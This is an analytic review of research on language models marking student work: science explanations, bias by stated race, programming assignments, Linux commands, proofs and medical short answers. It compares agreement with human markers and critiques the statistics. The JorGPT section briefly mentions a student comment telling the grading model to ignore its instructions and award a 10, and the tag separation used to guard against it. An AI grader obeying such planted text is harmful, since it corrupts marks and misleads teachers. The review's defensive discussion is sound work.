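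Without these rules, Mixtral matched the human markers' level on 33.5% of answers according to the paper's text, or 34.8% according to its table. With them, it matched on 50.4%. Agreement was low in both cases, and without the rules it was at best about as good as chance. The questions had two or three possible levels, and the researchers chose equal numbers of answers at each, so random guessing would match 50% of the time on a two-level question and 33% on a three-level one.

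Rubrics still make a large difference to newer models. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only the names of the levels, its QWK for overall performance on new questions was 0.32. With a description of what each level required, it was 0.67.

The evidence for shortcuts comes from rules that Mixtral wrote. Wu and colleagues asked it to write a rubric for each question, sometimes after showing it up to five marked answers. When it saw marked answers, it tended to write rules that only listed topics. For a question about heating water, one rule required the student to show the kinetic energy of the molecules before and after heating, but not to say that the energy increased. The fluent wrong answer about the sun and the cup could satisfy that rule.

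The researchers compared these rules with the human ones using a program that scored similarity of meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match fell from 0.66 when Mixtral had not seen marked answers to 0.35 when it had. The program did not match a rule that particles slow down in the cold with the human rule that they speed up in the heat. Wu and colleagues point out that the two are not quite interchangeable in a rubric, since a student may know one and not the other. When they examined the errors by hand, they found that this kind of mismatch was common in rubrics written without marked answers. Most of the faulty rules that Mixtral wrote after seeing marked answers contained no scientific reasoning.

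The poor rules made the marks only slightly less accurate. Mixtral's accuracy was 48.4% with the rules it wrote after seeing marked answers and 50.4% with the human rules. Its best result, 54.6%, came from rules it wrote after seeing the human rubrics for the other questions and a general description of each level for this one. Wu and colleagues note that students who mention the keywords have probably explained the science correctly too. Keyword rules could therefore work reasonably well until students learned that they could get marks just by using the keywords.

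Xiaoming Zhai, one of the researchers, calls the problem "over-inferring" in a University of Georgia account of the study. When a student mentions a rise in temperature, the model infers that the student also knows that the particles speed up. The study supports this only indirectly, because it analysed the rules Mixtral wrote and not the reasons for individual marks. A more direct test would give a model many pairs of answers like the two about the warming water and check whether it scored the correct one in each pair higher.

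### Spelling, phrasing and weak writers

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) added spelling errors to written answers and found that an automated scorer's average marks barely changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong. The misspelled answer about the water has errors in only about 12% of its characters. But the answers in that study were about topics such as planning group work, where the mark is less likely to depend on a single technical term.

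*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* tested altered student answers and found that paraphrasing had little effect on agreement, typing errors reduced it, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. A program chose the synonyms, and some changed the meaning, so the model may have been right to lower those marks. Replacing synonyms is particularly risky in science, where words that are interchangeable in everyday speech, such as "heat" and "temperature", mean different things.

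In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two open models gave essays lower marks when the phrasing was informal or non-native, but such phrasing did not lower their marks for mathematics or programming. The mathematics result is weak evidence of fairness, because the models gave nearly full marks to most mathematics answers regardless of phrasing. A science explanation has a right answer, like a calculation, but the student has to express it in words, as in an essay.

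*AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) examines physics explanations. It finds that AI gives too little credit, whereas Zhai found that it gives too much. Both errors could come from relying on wording, which would favour students who know the scientific terms and penalise those who understand the idea but struggle to express it.

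### When the prompt states who the student is

A grader could also treat students differently because of who they are. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice on 1 May 2024 and asked for a mark from 0 to 2 for spelling, grammar and other conventions of writing. One prompt said a "White" student had written it, and the other said a "Black" student had. ChatGPT gave the "White" student a 1 and the "Black" student a 0, with harsher comments.

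The comparison used one output for each label. ChatGPT can give different marks when it receives the same prompt again, so the pair cannot show whether the label caused the difference. Hardy presents it as an illustration of how easily bias can appear, and points out that a teacher may generate only one response. That is a good reason for concern, but the example doesn't support the abstract's broader claim that language models "demonstrate racial discrimination". To measure an effect, Hardy would have needed to run both prompts many times, preferably with many pieces of work.

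Hardy also ran a larger experiment, on teaching plans rather than marks. In July 2024, Hardy had Khan Academy's AI assistant, Khanmigo, write plans for a hypothetical third-grade pupil with special needs, varying only the pupil's stated race and the spacing of the prompt. Among the 69 distinct plans, 81% of the plans for White pupils included small-group or individual teaching by a teacher, compared with 43% for Hispanic pupils and 28% for Black pupils. Differences this large are hard to attribute to chance, although they come from one assistant and one short description of a child.

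The review *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises a comparable test that Melissa Warr ran on marks. ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing samples different scores when the prompt listed a different race, family income or type of school for the eighth-grade student.

A model may also infer a student's background without being told. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) asked GPT-4o to guess essay writers' gender and first language, then compared its scoring errors for correct and incorrect guesses. The paper concludes that errors for non-native speakers are larger when the model correctly identifies them, but results varied, and one set of essays showed the opposite. The model may also guess correctly more often when the writing has more non-native features, which could themselves affect the mark.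 Adding different labels to the same answer avoids this problem. A larger version of Hardy's test could do that with science answers, where the mark should depend on the science and not on spelling or grammar.

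## Grading programming assignments

Unlike a written explanation, a student's program can be run, and the result settles part of the mark. A function that returns 6.5 when it should return 6 is wrong, however sensible the code looks. But running the program doesn't show whether it is well designed and readable, or how close a failed attempt came to working.

Suppose students have to write a Python function that returns the average of the positive numbers in a list. One student submits this:

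```
def mean_positive(numbers):
    total = 1
    count = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > 0:
            total = total + n
            count = count + 1
    return total / count
```

The total should start at 0. Because it starts at 1, the function returns 6.5 instead of 6 for the list 4, −2, 8, and it gives a wrong answer for every other list too. The rest of the code is correct.

| Way of marking | Reasoning | Mark out of 10 |
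|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | Five tests worth 2 marks each, all failed | 0 |
| Lenient reader | Right method, one slip | 9 |
| Rubric based on steps | 2 marks each for the starting values, the loop, picking out positive numbers, updating the total and count, and returning the average | 8 |
| Rubric based mainly on output | 0 of 8 for correct output, 2 of 2 for readability and structure | 2 |

A teacher could defend any of these marks. A model that gave the function 8 would look accurate compared with a teacher using the first rubric and far too generous compared with one using the second. Courses differ this much in practice. The rubric in *CodEv* (Tseng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allots 80 of 100 marks to correct output, 10 to readability and 10 to functionality, while the rubric in *LLM-Based Rubric Grading for Programming Assignments* (2026) allots 60% to correctness.

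Tests also show only what happens on the chosen inputs. If the student had started the total at 0 but written "n >= 1" instead of "n > 0", the function would pass every test made up of whole numbers and fail on a list containing 0.5. Tests with good coverage can still provide a reference mark that doesn't depend on human judgement. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT as a Computer Programming Teaching Assistant* (2025) uses them to check a model's verdict on whether a function is correct. Human graders are a less certain reference. In Messer's study, their grades for correctness differed by 1.79 grades on average, and those for elegance, readability and documentation by less than 1.6.

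### What the model receives

In the simplest design, nothing runs the code, so the model has to work out what the program would do by reading it. *JorGPT* (Cisneros-González, Gordo-Herrera and colleagues, 2025) used this design for beginners' C programs at the Universidad Francisco de Vitoria in Spain. Each model received the task, a rubric and the code, and gave marks out of 10 for logic, documentation, efficiency, readability and compliance with the task. The researchers put the code in a separate message, between tags, in case a student had written a comment telling the model to ignore its instructions and award a 10.

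A second design, used in CodEv, gives the model each student's code together with its results on test data. For the function above, those results would show an output of 6.5 instead of 6, and the model would then have to find the cause and decide how much the error mattered.

Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) divided the work differently in *Rubric Is All You Need*. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, counted the syntax errors, and a separate program deducted marks for them. The language model had to treat the syntax as correct and grade only the logic.

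One of the paper's examples shows what tests and human graders can each miss. A student's Java method for reading cricket players from a file created a list in a way that Java doesn't allow, so it would not compile and would fail every test. The human graders gave it 8 out of 9, including the mark for opening "the specified file", although the method ignores the file name it receives and always opens the same file. A test with a different file would have caught this once the list was fixed.

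Neither study compared the same model with and without the test or compiler output, so they don't show how much that output helps.

A third design combines several marks. Tseng and colleagues asked each model to mark the same program ten times and took the most common mark. They tested this on 30 students' programs for each of three problems and compared the results with teaching assistants' marks. The average error was 6.3 points out of 100 for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but 17.2 and 20.6 for two smaller models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the smaller models' errors to between 12 and 13 points and made almost no difference to the larger models' errors. *StepGrade* (2025), which used 30 Python assignments, also found closer agreement with human marks when a model worked step by step through functionality, code quality and efficiency.

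Repeated marking protects against an occasional odd result, but it cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time. If the model takes five marks off the averaging function in all ten runs, the voted mark includes the same deduction. Gemma2 9B was the most consistent of the four models Tseng and colleagues tested, but one of the two least accurate. Different models may make different mistakes, so Pathak and colleagues combined marks from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

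### Rubrics for one question

Pathak and colleagues also tested whether a model needs a rubric written for each question. A general rubric might ask about correctness and efficiency in any program, while a question-specific rubric lists the steps of one or more solutions. Their question-specific rubric for a program that checks whether two words are anagrams listed three methods: adding up the letters of one word and subtracting those of the other, counting the letters of each word separately and comparing the counts, or sorting both words and checking whether they match. The model first identified the student's method and then marked the program against the steps for that method.

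| Work | Correlation with a general rubric | Correlation with a question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 80 scripts from an object-oriented programming exam | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The specific rubric helped only on the algorithm problems. Students can solve an algorithm problem in several ways, and one model solution is little help in grading solutions that take a different approach. In the exam, students filled in parts of a program that the instructor had laid out, so most of their solutions resembled the model solution that the graders also received.

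The human graders had used the specific rubric, so a model given that rubric had the exact criteria behind their marks. This is useful to a department that wants to reproduce its own marks, but the higher correlation doesn't show that the specific rubric measures programming ability better.

The model's agreement with human marks also depended on how it received the rubric. When it marked the exam with the whole rubric in one prompt, its marks averaged about 3 points out of 35 above the human marks and correlated with them at 0.91. When it received one rubric item at a time, its marks were 11.5 points below the human marks and the correlation fell to 0.74, even though the prompt included an instruction to mark liberally.

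Pathak and colleagues suggest that a model applies an item more strictly when it judges that item alone. A student may also lose several marks for one mistake. For example, if a model is asked only whether the function above returns the average, it could reasonably answer no, even though another item has already penalised the wrong starting value.

### Conflicting results

Other studies have tested model graders in ordinary courses, with very different results. *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses* (Qiu, Azimi and Lensky, 2026) reports a pilot in a first-year engineering course with 191 students at UNSW Canberra. *AI-Powered Learning* (Bernik, Radošević and Čep, 2025) covers the grading of three exercises from a C++ course. *Evaluating ChatGPT for Grading Programming Assignments* (Abualkishik, Turaev and colleagues, 2026) uses work from three institutions, and *Benchmarking AI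 Models for Grading CS Assignments Across Multiple Domains* (Horváth, Tomaščík and colleagues, 2026) uses work from the Technical University of Košice in Slovakia.

| Study | Work | Model | Pearson correlation with human marks | Signed bias, as % of the marks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 79 Python notebooks | Not named | −0.18 | About −20 |
| Bernik and colleagues | 175 C++ submissions, three exercises | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73, 0.55, 0.71 | −15, −38, −30 |
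| Cisneros-González and colleagues | 672 C submissions | Six models | Above 0.9 for three, above 0.8 for three | Varied by model |
| Abualkishik and colleagues | 146 Python, 188 C++ and 200 Java assignments | GPT-4o | 0.90, 0.92, 0.91 | −2, −5, −4 |
| Horváth and colleagues | Three Java assignments from 178 projects | GPT-4o | Within 0.1 of zero on two, up to 0.54 on the third | Not reported |

The named models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them all. The table therefore shows how these designs performed with older models, and the conflict between the results is more informative than any one score.

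Bernik and colleagues report moderate to high correlations between the model's marks and teachers' marks in one course, although Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues cite the paper for a high correlation across several courses. The correlation was weakest on the mid-semester exercise, where teachers gave an average of 1.83 out of 4 and the model gave an average of 0.33. The model must have given most students a mark near zero, which left it little room to distinguish between them.

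The abstract of *JorGPT* reports an adjusted R² of 0.916, but this doesn't describe raw agreement. Cisneros-González and colleagues fitted a regression to the instructors' marks on 547 submissions, which produced the formula

adjusted mark = 0.31 + 0.36 × DeepSeek + 0.10 × GPT-4o + 0.54 × o3-mini.

The R² measures how closely this formula reproduces the instructors' marks after the fitting has removed any constant harshness. The raw correlations, which are also high, are better evidence. The regression on o3-mini's marks alone had an adjusted R² of 0.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94.

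On the 125 submissions kept back for testing, the formula's average error was 0.54 marks out of 10. The researchers say that 90% of the errors were no larger than half a mark. The remaining tenth must therefore have averaged at least 0.9 marks, or about 3 marks if the smaller errors averaged a quarter of a mark. In most of the cases with larger errors, the formula failed a student whom the instructor had passed.

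In Abualkishik and colleagues' study, too, large individual errors are possible despite the strong correlations. On the C++ assignments, the Bland–Altman limits ran from 18 points below the faculty mark to 8 above it. The published limits for Python, −9 to +10, are narrower, but they don't fit the study's average marks and paired t-test, which imply limits of about −17 to +13.

### Possible explanations

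A narrow range of human marks lowers correlations. Most of the marks at UNSW Canberra were between 80 and 100, but their standard deviation was still about 13 points, compared with about 17 for the Python assignments that Abualkishik and colleagues studied. If a model's errors stayed the same size, this difference would reduce a correlation of 0.90 only to about 0.84. Spread matters more in interpreting the Java exam results of Pathak and colleagues, who chose 20 scripts from each of four mark ranges. Those scripts probably varied more than an ordinary class's would.

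Chance doesn't explain the UNSW result either. With 79 submissions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.05, which excludes even a weak positive correlation of 0.1. Disagreement between tutors would lower the correlation, and Qiu and colleagues say tutors on the course apply the rubric unevenly. But even if the reliability of one tutor's marks were only 0.2, a perfect grader would correlate with them at 0.45.

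A fault in the software is a more likely explanation. The system tried to grade 120 submissions, but 41 failed to get through and went to manual review. In one published example of its feedback, the system reported that it could not evaluate the work because the code and text were missing. If similar faults affected some of the 79 submissions that got through, their marks would partly depend on what the software had extracted. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

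The system's design may also have made the marks harsher. For one of the two assignments, it split the rubric into 24 modules, some of which received only part of the student's work. This resembles the item-by-item marking that made Pathak and colleagues' grader mark so harshly, although that grader still ranked students in roughly the right order.

Qiu and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. Both sets of marks have a tail of low scores, which they take as a sign that the system and the tutors recognise similar differences in quality. Similar distributions cannot show this, because two graders can give the same set of marks to different answers. In the invented example of five answers, Machine C used the same marks as the teacher but gave them in reverse order.

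Rubric detail cannot explain the whole conflict, because Qiu and colleagues also had a detailed rubric. Test results in the prompt don't explain it either. The Spanish models and GPT-4o reached correlations around 0.9 on short programs by reading code alone, while the UNSW system included unit tests. The C++ course supplied a testing record, but it showed how much of the program the student had run during development, not whether the output was correct. The model had to deduct a point for each untested stage.

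The Slovak results are the hardest to explain. Horváth and colleagues found that GPT-4o's marks on two assignments barely agreed with the teachers' marks but stayed consistent when the prompt changed, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98 between prompts. The researchers do not report how closely two teachers would have agreed.

They nevertheless conclude that models work best on structured programming tasks. GPT-4o made smaller average errors than the other models on these assignments, but, as with the Durham essays, the average error can be small even when there is no agreement on which work is better.

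On documents from 12 software-planning projects, Qwen 2.5, a small open model, reached a correlation of up to 0.56, while GPT-4o reached 0.30. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because GPT-4o received the original files, with their layout, and the open models received only extracted text. Twelve projects is also a very small sample.

### Errors in reading code

Model graders sometimes report faults that don't exist. In one C problem from the CodEv study, students had to check whether four angles can belong to a cyclic quadrilateral, a four-sided shape whose corners all lie on one circle. One student's program checks that each pair of opposite angles adds up to 180°. Llama 3.1 70B commented that this condition might not always be enough, but it is. The same comment praised the program for handling invalid input correctly, then criticised its handling of non-integer input.

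Models also fault programs for omitting things the task doesn't require. In an example from Tseng and colleagues, the problem only asks students to check whether a number is greater than one, but a model might criticise a program for not also checking that the number is whole. The extra check would improve the program, but its absence isn't a good reason to deduct marks. Such criticism can be useful when the tests are weak. In some cases, the models pointed out errors that human graders relying on the tests had overlooked, because the errors would appear only with inputs outside the test data, such as very large numbers.

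Missed bugs are harder to count, because someone has to know that the bug is there. Abualkishik and colleagues cite an early study in which ChatGPT and Bard were right only about half the time on concurrent programs, which carry out several tasks at once. Tests are also less decisive for these programs, since an error may appear in one run and not the next. In the Slovak study, Llama 3.1 often gave full credit to incomplete Java solutions.

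A model may find the right bug but weigh it differently from a teacher. In one of the Spanish submissions, the program multiplied by 12 instead of by the first number the user had entered. All five models whose feedback the researchers printed found this mistake. The instructor gave the work 8 out of 10, and the models gave it between 6.0 and 6.8.

The bug explains only part of the deduction. GPT-4.1 gave 5 out of 10 for logic, which alone would have lowered the total to 9 out of 10, but it also gave the other four categories an average of 6.25. The models were also stricter than the instructor about style in a working program. They gave it between 8.0 and 9.6, while the instructor gave it 10, and their criticisms were mostly small ones about comments and presentation.

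A rubric can also lead a model to penalise a correct program. Abualkishik and colleagues had GPT-4o mark one correct Fibonacci program with four rubrics. The program scored 8 out of 8 for completeness and correctness, but 3 out of 8 for error handling and use of data structures. The model took off two marks because the program used simple variables instead of lists or other structures, even though the question had told students to use exactly those variables.

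Bernik and colleagues suggest that their model graded harshly partly because it undervalued unusual solutions. This is plausible, but they infer it from the lower marks and do not count such cases. In an example from Horváth and colleagues, GPT-4o gave a creative Java solution a B when prompted for a justification and a C when prompted only for a number, while Llama 3.1 gave it a D. The program also contained logical errors, so the lower grades may have been fair. Better evidence comes from algorithm problems, where a rubric listing several methods greatly improved agreement.

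Programming offers a more direct way to test this. Researchers could select programs that pass a thorough set of tests, group them by method, and compare the models' correctness marks for common and unusual methods. Every program would work, so a lower average for the unusual ones would be a grading error, which researchers could detect without human marks.

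## Conceptual complexity and agreement

A department that plans to have a model grade the simple exam questions and people grade the complex ones is assuming that the model agrees less with human markers as questions become more complex. But a question can be complex in at least four senses: it can demand hard thinking, involve many linked steps, have a wide range of acceptable answers, or be one on which human markers disagree. Each question below is high in one sense and low in the other three.

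| Sense of complexity | Question |
|---|---|
| Thinking demanded | A lift's cable snaps just as a passenger lets go of a ball. Ignoring friction, how does the ball's height above the lift floor change as the lift falls? |
| Linked steps | Convert three weeks to seconds, showing the days, hours and minutes on the way. |
| Range of acceptable answers | Name a metal. |
| Human disagreement | Copy this circuit diagram, for up to five marks for neatness. |

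The first question takes some insight, because the student has to see that the ball and the floor fall together. But the only right answer is "it doesn't change", which no marker would dispute. The third question has dozens of right answers, but each is easy to check.

In real exams, the four factors often increase together. A long proof usually demands hard thinking, has many steps and allows several approaches, and its markers may disagree about gaps in the argument. If a model marked proofs badly, that alone would not show which factor was responsible.

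### Linux commands at four levels

In their Linux study, Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues tried to measure the effect of complexity directly. Second-year computer engineering students took a 90-minute, closed-book exam with 16 questions. The three instructors and four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro and GLM 5) marked the same 1,200 answers. The models, all of which now have successors, marked them with and without the instructors' rubric.

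Each question had a level from 1 to 4. The scale comes from Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *CogTax*, who give an example command for each level:

```
Level 1   ls --inode more/less/cities1 link_cities1
Level 2   mkdir -v more more/less
Level 3   wc -l states galicia/pairs >> galicia/heads
Level 4   cut -f1,4 spain/cities | grep "[02468]$" | sort > spain/filters/secondfilter
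```

The first command lists two files with their identifying numbers. The second creates a folder with another folder inside it. The third counts the lines in two files and appends the result to a third. The last takes two columns from a table of cities, keeps the lines that end in an even digit, sorts them and saves them.

A command's level is the higher of two ratings, one for the thinking it demands and one for its effect on the computer. A short command can therefore have a high level. The symbol "&", which runs a program in the background, is a single character at level 4. In a sample of exam commands that Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues analysed, every answer at levels 1 to 3 consisted of one command, while answers at level 4 averaged 1.7 commands. Level 4 therefore combines harder thinking, larger effects and more steps. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also uncertain, because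 *CogTax* puts the pipe symbol, which passes one command's output to the next, at level 4, while the exam study lists simple pipes under level 3.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between each model's marks and the instructors' consensus.

| Model | Rubric | All answers | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.820 |
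| | Yes | 0.863 | 0.894 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | No | 0.829 | 0.871 | 0.762 | 0.844 | 0.853 |
| | Yes | 0.888 | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| GLM 5 | No | 0.793 | 0.827 | 0.712 | 0.795 | 0.852 |
| | Yes | 0.844 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.753 | 0.728 | 0.820 |
| | Yes | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.820 |

The three instructors had an ICC of 0.949 with one another, and the best model, Gemini with the rubric, reached 0.888. The instructors' ICC measures absolute agreement, while the models' measures only consistency, which ignores uniform harshness. This difference matters little for Gemini, because its quadratic weighted kappa, which takes uniform harshness into account, was almost the same at 0.886.

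Gemini gained more from the choice of reference mark. The researchers compared it with a consensus of three people, but compared the people only with one another. If the consensus was an average, a fairer human benchmark would be one instructor's correlation with the average of the other two, which should be about

0.949 / √[(1 + 0.949) / 2] ≈ 0.96.

The gap between Gemini and a human marker was therefore slightly larger than the published figures suggest.

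The rubric raised the models' overall ICCs by 0.051 to 0.068. The best and worst models differed by 0.050 without the rubric and 0.044 with it, so Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rubric matters more than the choice of model. However, the gain from the rubric was only slightly larger than the difference between models. They also tested only one rubric, so they show that having a detailed rubric helps, but not that a better one would help more. If the models received the printed "no rubric" template, which includes the correct answer, the gain came from the other parts of the rubric.

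### Whether the harder commands lowered agreement

The paper's figures do not support its abstract's claim that agreement "declined consistently" as the level rose, or the researchers' recommendation of human review for levels 3 and 4. The ICC did not fall at every step for any of the four models, with or without the rubric. Averaged over the models, it was 0.83, 0.75, 0.79 and 0.84 at the four levels without the rubric, and 0.87, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.86 with it. Without the rubric, agreement was weakest at level 2, which covers tasks such as creating and copying files. Students found those questions about as easy as those at level 1.

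With the rubric, agreement was highest at level 1, but by less than 0.02 on average. That is smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 0.03 for an ICC of 0.86 with about 300 answers, the average per level. The answers also come from only 16 questions, about four per level, so one awkward question could easily produce a difference this small.

Even a clear decline could have had other explanations. The instructors might also have agreed less on the harder questions, but the researchers report human agreement only for the exam as a whole. For each level, they report only the average human mark, which fell from 64% at level 1 to 49% at level 4. An average of 49% could mean that about half the answers were right and the rest wrong, or that most were half right.

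Half-right answers are harder to mark because they require a decision about partial credit. They also narrow the spread of marks, which lowers the ICC even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose a grader has an ICC of 0.87 on a question where 64% of answers deserve full marks and the rest deserve none. The table shows what the ICC would be, with errors of the same size, on a harder question with an average mark of 50%.

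| Marks that the answers deserve | Variance of those marks | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Half zero, half full | 0.250 | 0.88 |
| A third zero, a third half, a third full | 0.167 | 0.83 |

The half-right answers alone lower the ICC by 0.05, more than the average difference between any two levels with the rubric. In the Linux exam, the instructors gave 50% to 70% of the marks to about 17% of answers. The researchers don't report how many of these answers were at each level.

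When the researchers read individual answers, they found a more specific problem. Some students created a file or folder in one question and used it in a later one, and the models marked the later command down because its path did not match the reference solution. For instance, a student who had named a folder "towns" instead of "cities" could lose marks again for correctly copying a file into "towns". The researchers describe the 16 exercises as independent, and each prompt contained only one question, so the model had no information about the folder created earlier.

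Like a carried-through error in a physics exam, this difficulty comes from linked steps, and it can affect an easy command as much as a hard one. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues doubt that supplying the whole exam would fully solve it, because instructors also work out what a student was trying to do. They did not test this, and they do not report how many answers were affected.

### A proof in five linked parts

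Linked questions were hard to grade even when the grader had the earlier answers. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied an undergraduate computer science course on economics and computing. They sampled 30 students' submissions for the hardest proof question on one assignment, a question with five sequential parts.

A graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate assistant and a model grader marked each submission. The model grader used three copies of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Two copies marked the work independently, and the third chose between their marks. The course team picked o3-mini because they liked its solutions to the course's problems, which tested its ability to solve problems rather than to grade student work.

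Markers chose one level on a scale for solution quality and one on a scale for writing quality. On the scale printed for a sample problem, a fully correct solution earns 8 points, and one with all the main ideas but minor flaws earns 6.5. The table shows how often two markers chose the same level for solution quality.

| Part | Graduate and undergraduate | Graduate and model | Undergraduate and model |
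|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| B | 100% | 73% | 73% |
| C | 73% | 63% | 63% |
| D | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| E | 93% | 33% | 33% |
| All parts | 87% | 67% | 63% |

On part E, the model agreed with the graduate assistant on 10 of the 30 submissions, while the graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed with each other on 28. Human disagreement therefore cannot explain the model's poor result. On part D, where the assistants often disagreed, the model matched the graduate assistant almost as often as the undergraduate did. Agreement on writing quality for part E was also lower between the graduate assistant and the model (63%) than between the two assistants (93%).

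Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that agreement drops on later parts that depend on earlier ones. But the gap between human agreement and the model's agreement with the graduate assistant doesn't grow steadily: it is 27 percentage points on part B, 10 on part C, 3 on part D and 60 on part E. Most of the evidence for an effect of linked steps therefore comes from part E, and the researchers don't print the question for that part.

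Exact agreement may also make the problem on part E look worse than it was. If nearly every student deserved full marks, the assistants would easily agree with each other. A model that placed most submissions one level lower would seldom match their grades exactly, even though its grades would be only 1.5 points out of 8 lower on the sample scale. The researchers don't report how large the differences were.

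The model's marks differed from the assistants' for several reasons. The model often found real mistakes but treated them as more serious than the assistants did. It lowered the mark when a student skipped steps, even if the course allowed students to skip them. It also sometimes penalised a proof for taking a different approach from the instructor's, although the prompt included an instruction, given twice and partly in capitals, that the two did not have to match.

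The sample problem shows how a skipped step can divide markers. Students must prove that someone who buys random trading cards one at a time needs on the order of n log n packs, on average, to collect all n cards. A collector who already has i of them gets a new one with probability (n − i)/n, so the average wait for the next new card is n/(n − i) packs. Adding up the waits gives

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n),

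which grows like n log n. A student might state the average wait without deriving it. Whether this is a gap depends on what the course has already covered, and the rubric asks only for "an appropriate level of detail". An assistant who has taught the course knows what that means, but a model has to guess. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend that grading tools let staff write down such conventions, though they did not test whether this would raise agreement.

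A preliminary trial provides some evidence that mistakes are hard to mark even in short answers. With the type of prompt later used in the study, o3-mini matched the human grader on 85% of short-answer submissions without mistakes, but on only 25% of those with mistakes (95% interval 15% to 55%). On longer proofs, it matched the human grade for solution quality on 52% of submissions without mistakes and 26% of those with mistakes. The trial used only four problems. Still, comparing short and long questions could be misleading if one group contained more flawed work.

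The model's attention to missing detail was more welcome in written comments. Another 13 assistants ranked comments without knowing who had written them, with writing their own from scratch as an additional option. In the 81 rankings where both human graders had left comments, the model's comments came first 28 times, the graduate's 25 times and the undergraduate's 15 times, while writing from scratch came first 13 times. Opinion was divided, as the model's comments also came last 23 times, and the graduate's had a slightly better average rank.

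Where neither human grader had commented, the assistants preferred to write their own comments in 60 of 112 rankings. They liked the detail in the model's comments when a proof had major errors but found it excessive when the work was good. The rankings record which comments the assistants would rather use, but not whether the comments were correct or whether students learned from them.

### Checklists and expert judgement

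In a postgraduate medical course, ChatGPT graded best on questions with a fixed list of acceptable answers. Jade and Yartsev (2025), in *ChatGPT for Automated Grading of Short Answer Questions in Mechanical Ventilation*, tested it on 557 answers from 215 students in a University of Sydney course that teaches doctors and other staff to manage critically ill patients on breathing machines. ChatGPT marked each answer in five separate sessions, and the researchers compared its average mark with one expert's. They identify the model as both GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which are now old.

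Agreement was poor overall. The ICC was 0.27 for consistency and 0.20 for absolute agreement, and the model's marks averaged 1.34 points out of 10 below the expert's. About 63% of its marks differed from the expert's by more than one point, the largest difference the researchers considered acceptable. The researchers also calculated the ICC separately for four types of rubric.

| Type of rubric | Example from the course | ICC, consistency |
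|---|---|---|
| Checklist | List the options for managing a patient, with one mark for each of four named treatments | 0.21 |
| Prescriptive | Explain one treatment, on a scale from "not evident" to "excellent" | 0.09 |
| Evaluative | Justify the chosen rescue techniques and explain how the evidence supports them | 0.07 |
| Analytic | Choose at least two rescue techniques for a patient whose oxygen level keeps falling | 0.04 |

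Jade and Yartsev report that the model agreed best with the expert on checklist and prescriptive items, and worst on evaluative and analytic ones. The advantage for checklist items is clearer than the order of the other three types, which differ by only 0.05, and the table has no confidence intervals. Agreement was very low even on checklist items.

Disagreement between human experts could explain some of this pattern, so it does not establish that the model could recognise facts but not judge reasoning. Justifying a treatment takes more thinking than listing treatments, but it also has more acceptable answers, and two experts might disagree more about which is best. Only one expert's mark was available for each answer, so we cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from such disagreement.

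The analytic rubric also gives partial credit for a reasonable technique that was "not on the list", but the printed version doesn't include the list. An expert in intensive care would know which techniques belonged there. The model may have had to infer them, and its choices could differ from the expert's without being medically wrong.

### Replacing one human rater

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The study used 631 answers in German from an assessment in which students searched the web and then wrote a response. The economics tasks included arguing for and against personalised "nudges" to save energy, and the medical tasks included diagnosing a toddler's ear infection. Two to five people had rated each answer.

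The researchers replaced one person's ratings with a model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among groups of raters. For 91 of 103 criteria, at least one such replacement did not lower alpha. Each of these replacements used a single model with a single prompt, despite the word "ensembles" in the paper's title, and the best model and prompt varied between criteria.

The 91 criteria show what was possible with the best choice of model, prompt and person to replace. The researchers tried 15 open models with many prompts and replaced each person in turn. This gave 20,464 results, or about 200 per criterion, and agreement held up in only 14.6% of them. With so many attempts, some successes could be due to chance, and the researchers selected the best cases and reported results on the same answers. A department would have to choose a model and prompt using one set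 of answers and test them on another.

Low agreement is also easier to maintain. The human raters reached at least tentatively acceptable agreement on only 37 of the 103 criteria. When they judged whether answers about nudging reached a clear conclusion, their alpha was 0.04, barely better than chance. It rose to 0.47 when the best model replaced one of them. Baumartz and colleagues note that one rater applied this criterion very differently from the others, so removing that person may explain much of the rise.

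The criteria also differ in complexity. Some concern form, such as whether the answer reaches a conclusion. Others concern structure, such as coherence, or knowledge of the subject, such as whether an economic argument makes sense. Baumartz and colleagues found no visible difference in performance between these groups. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models fail whenever a judgement requires more thought, because the best of 200 attempts can look good even if most models performed poorly.

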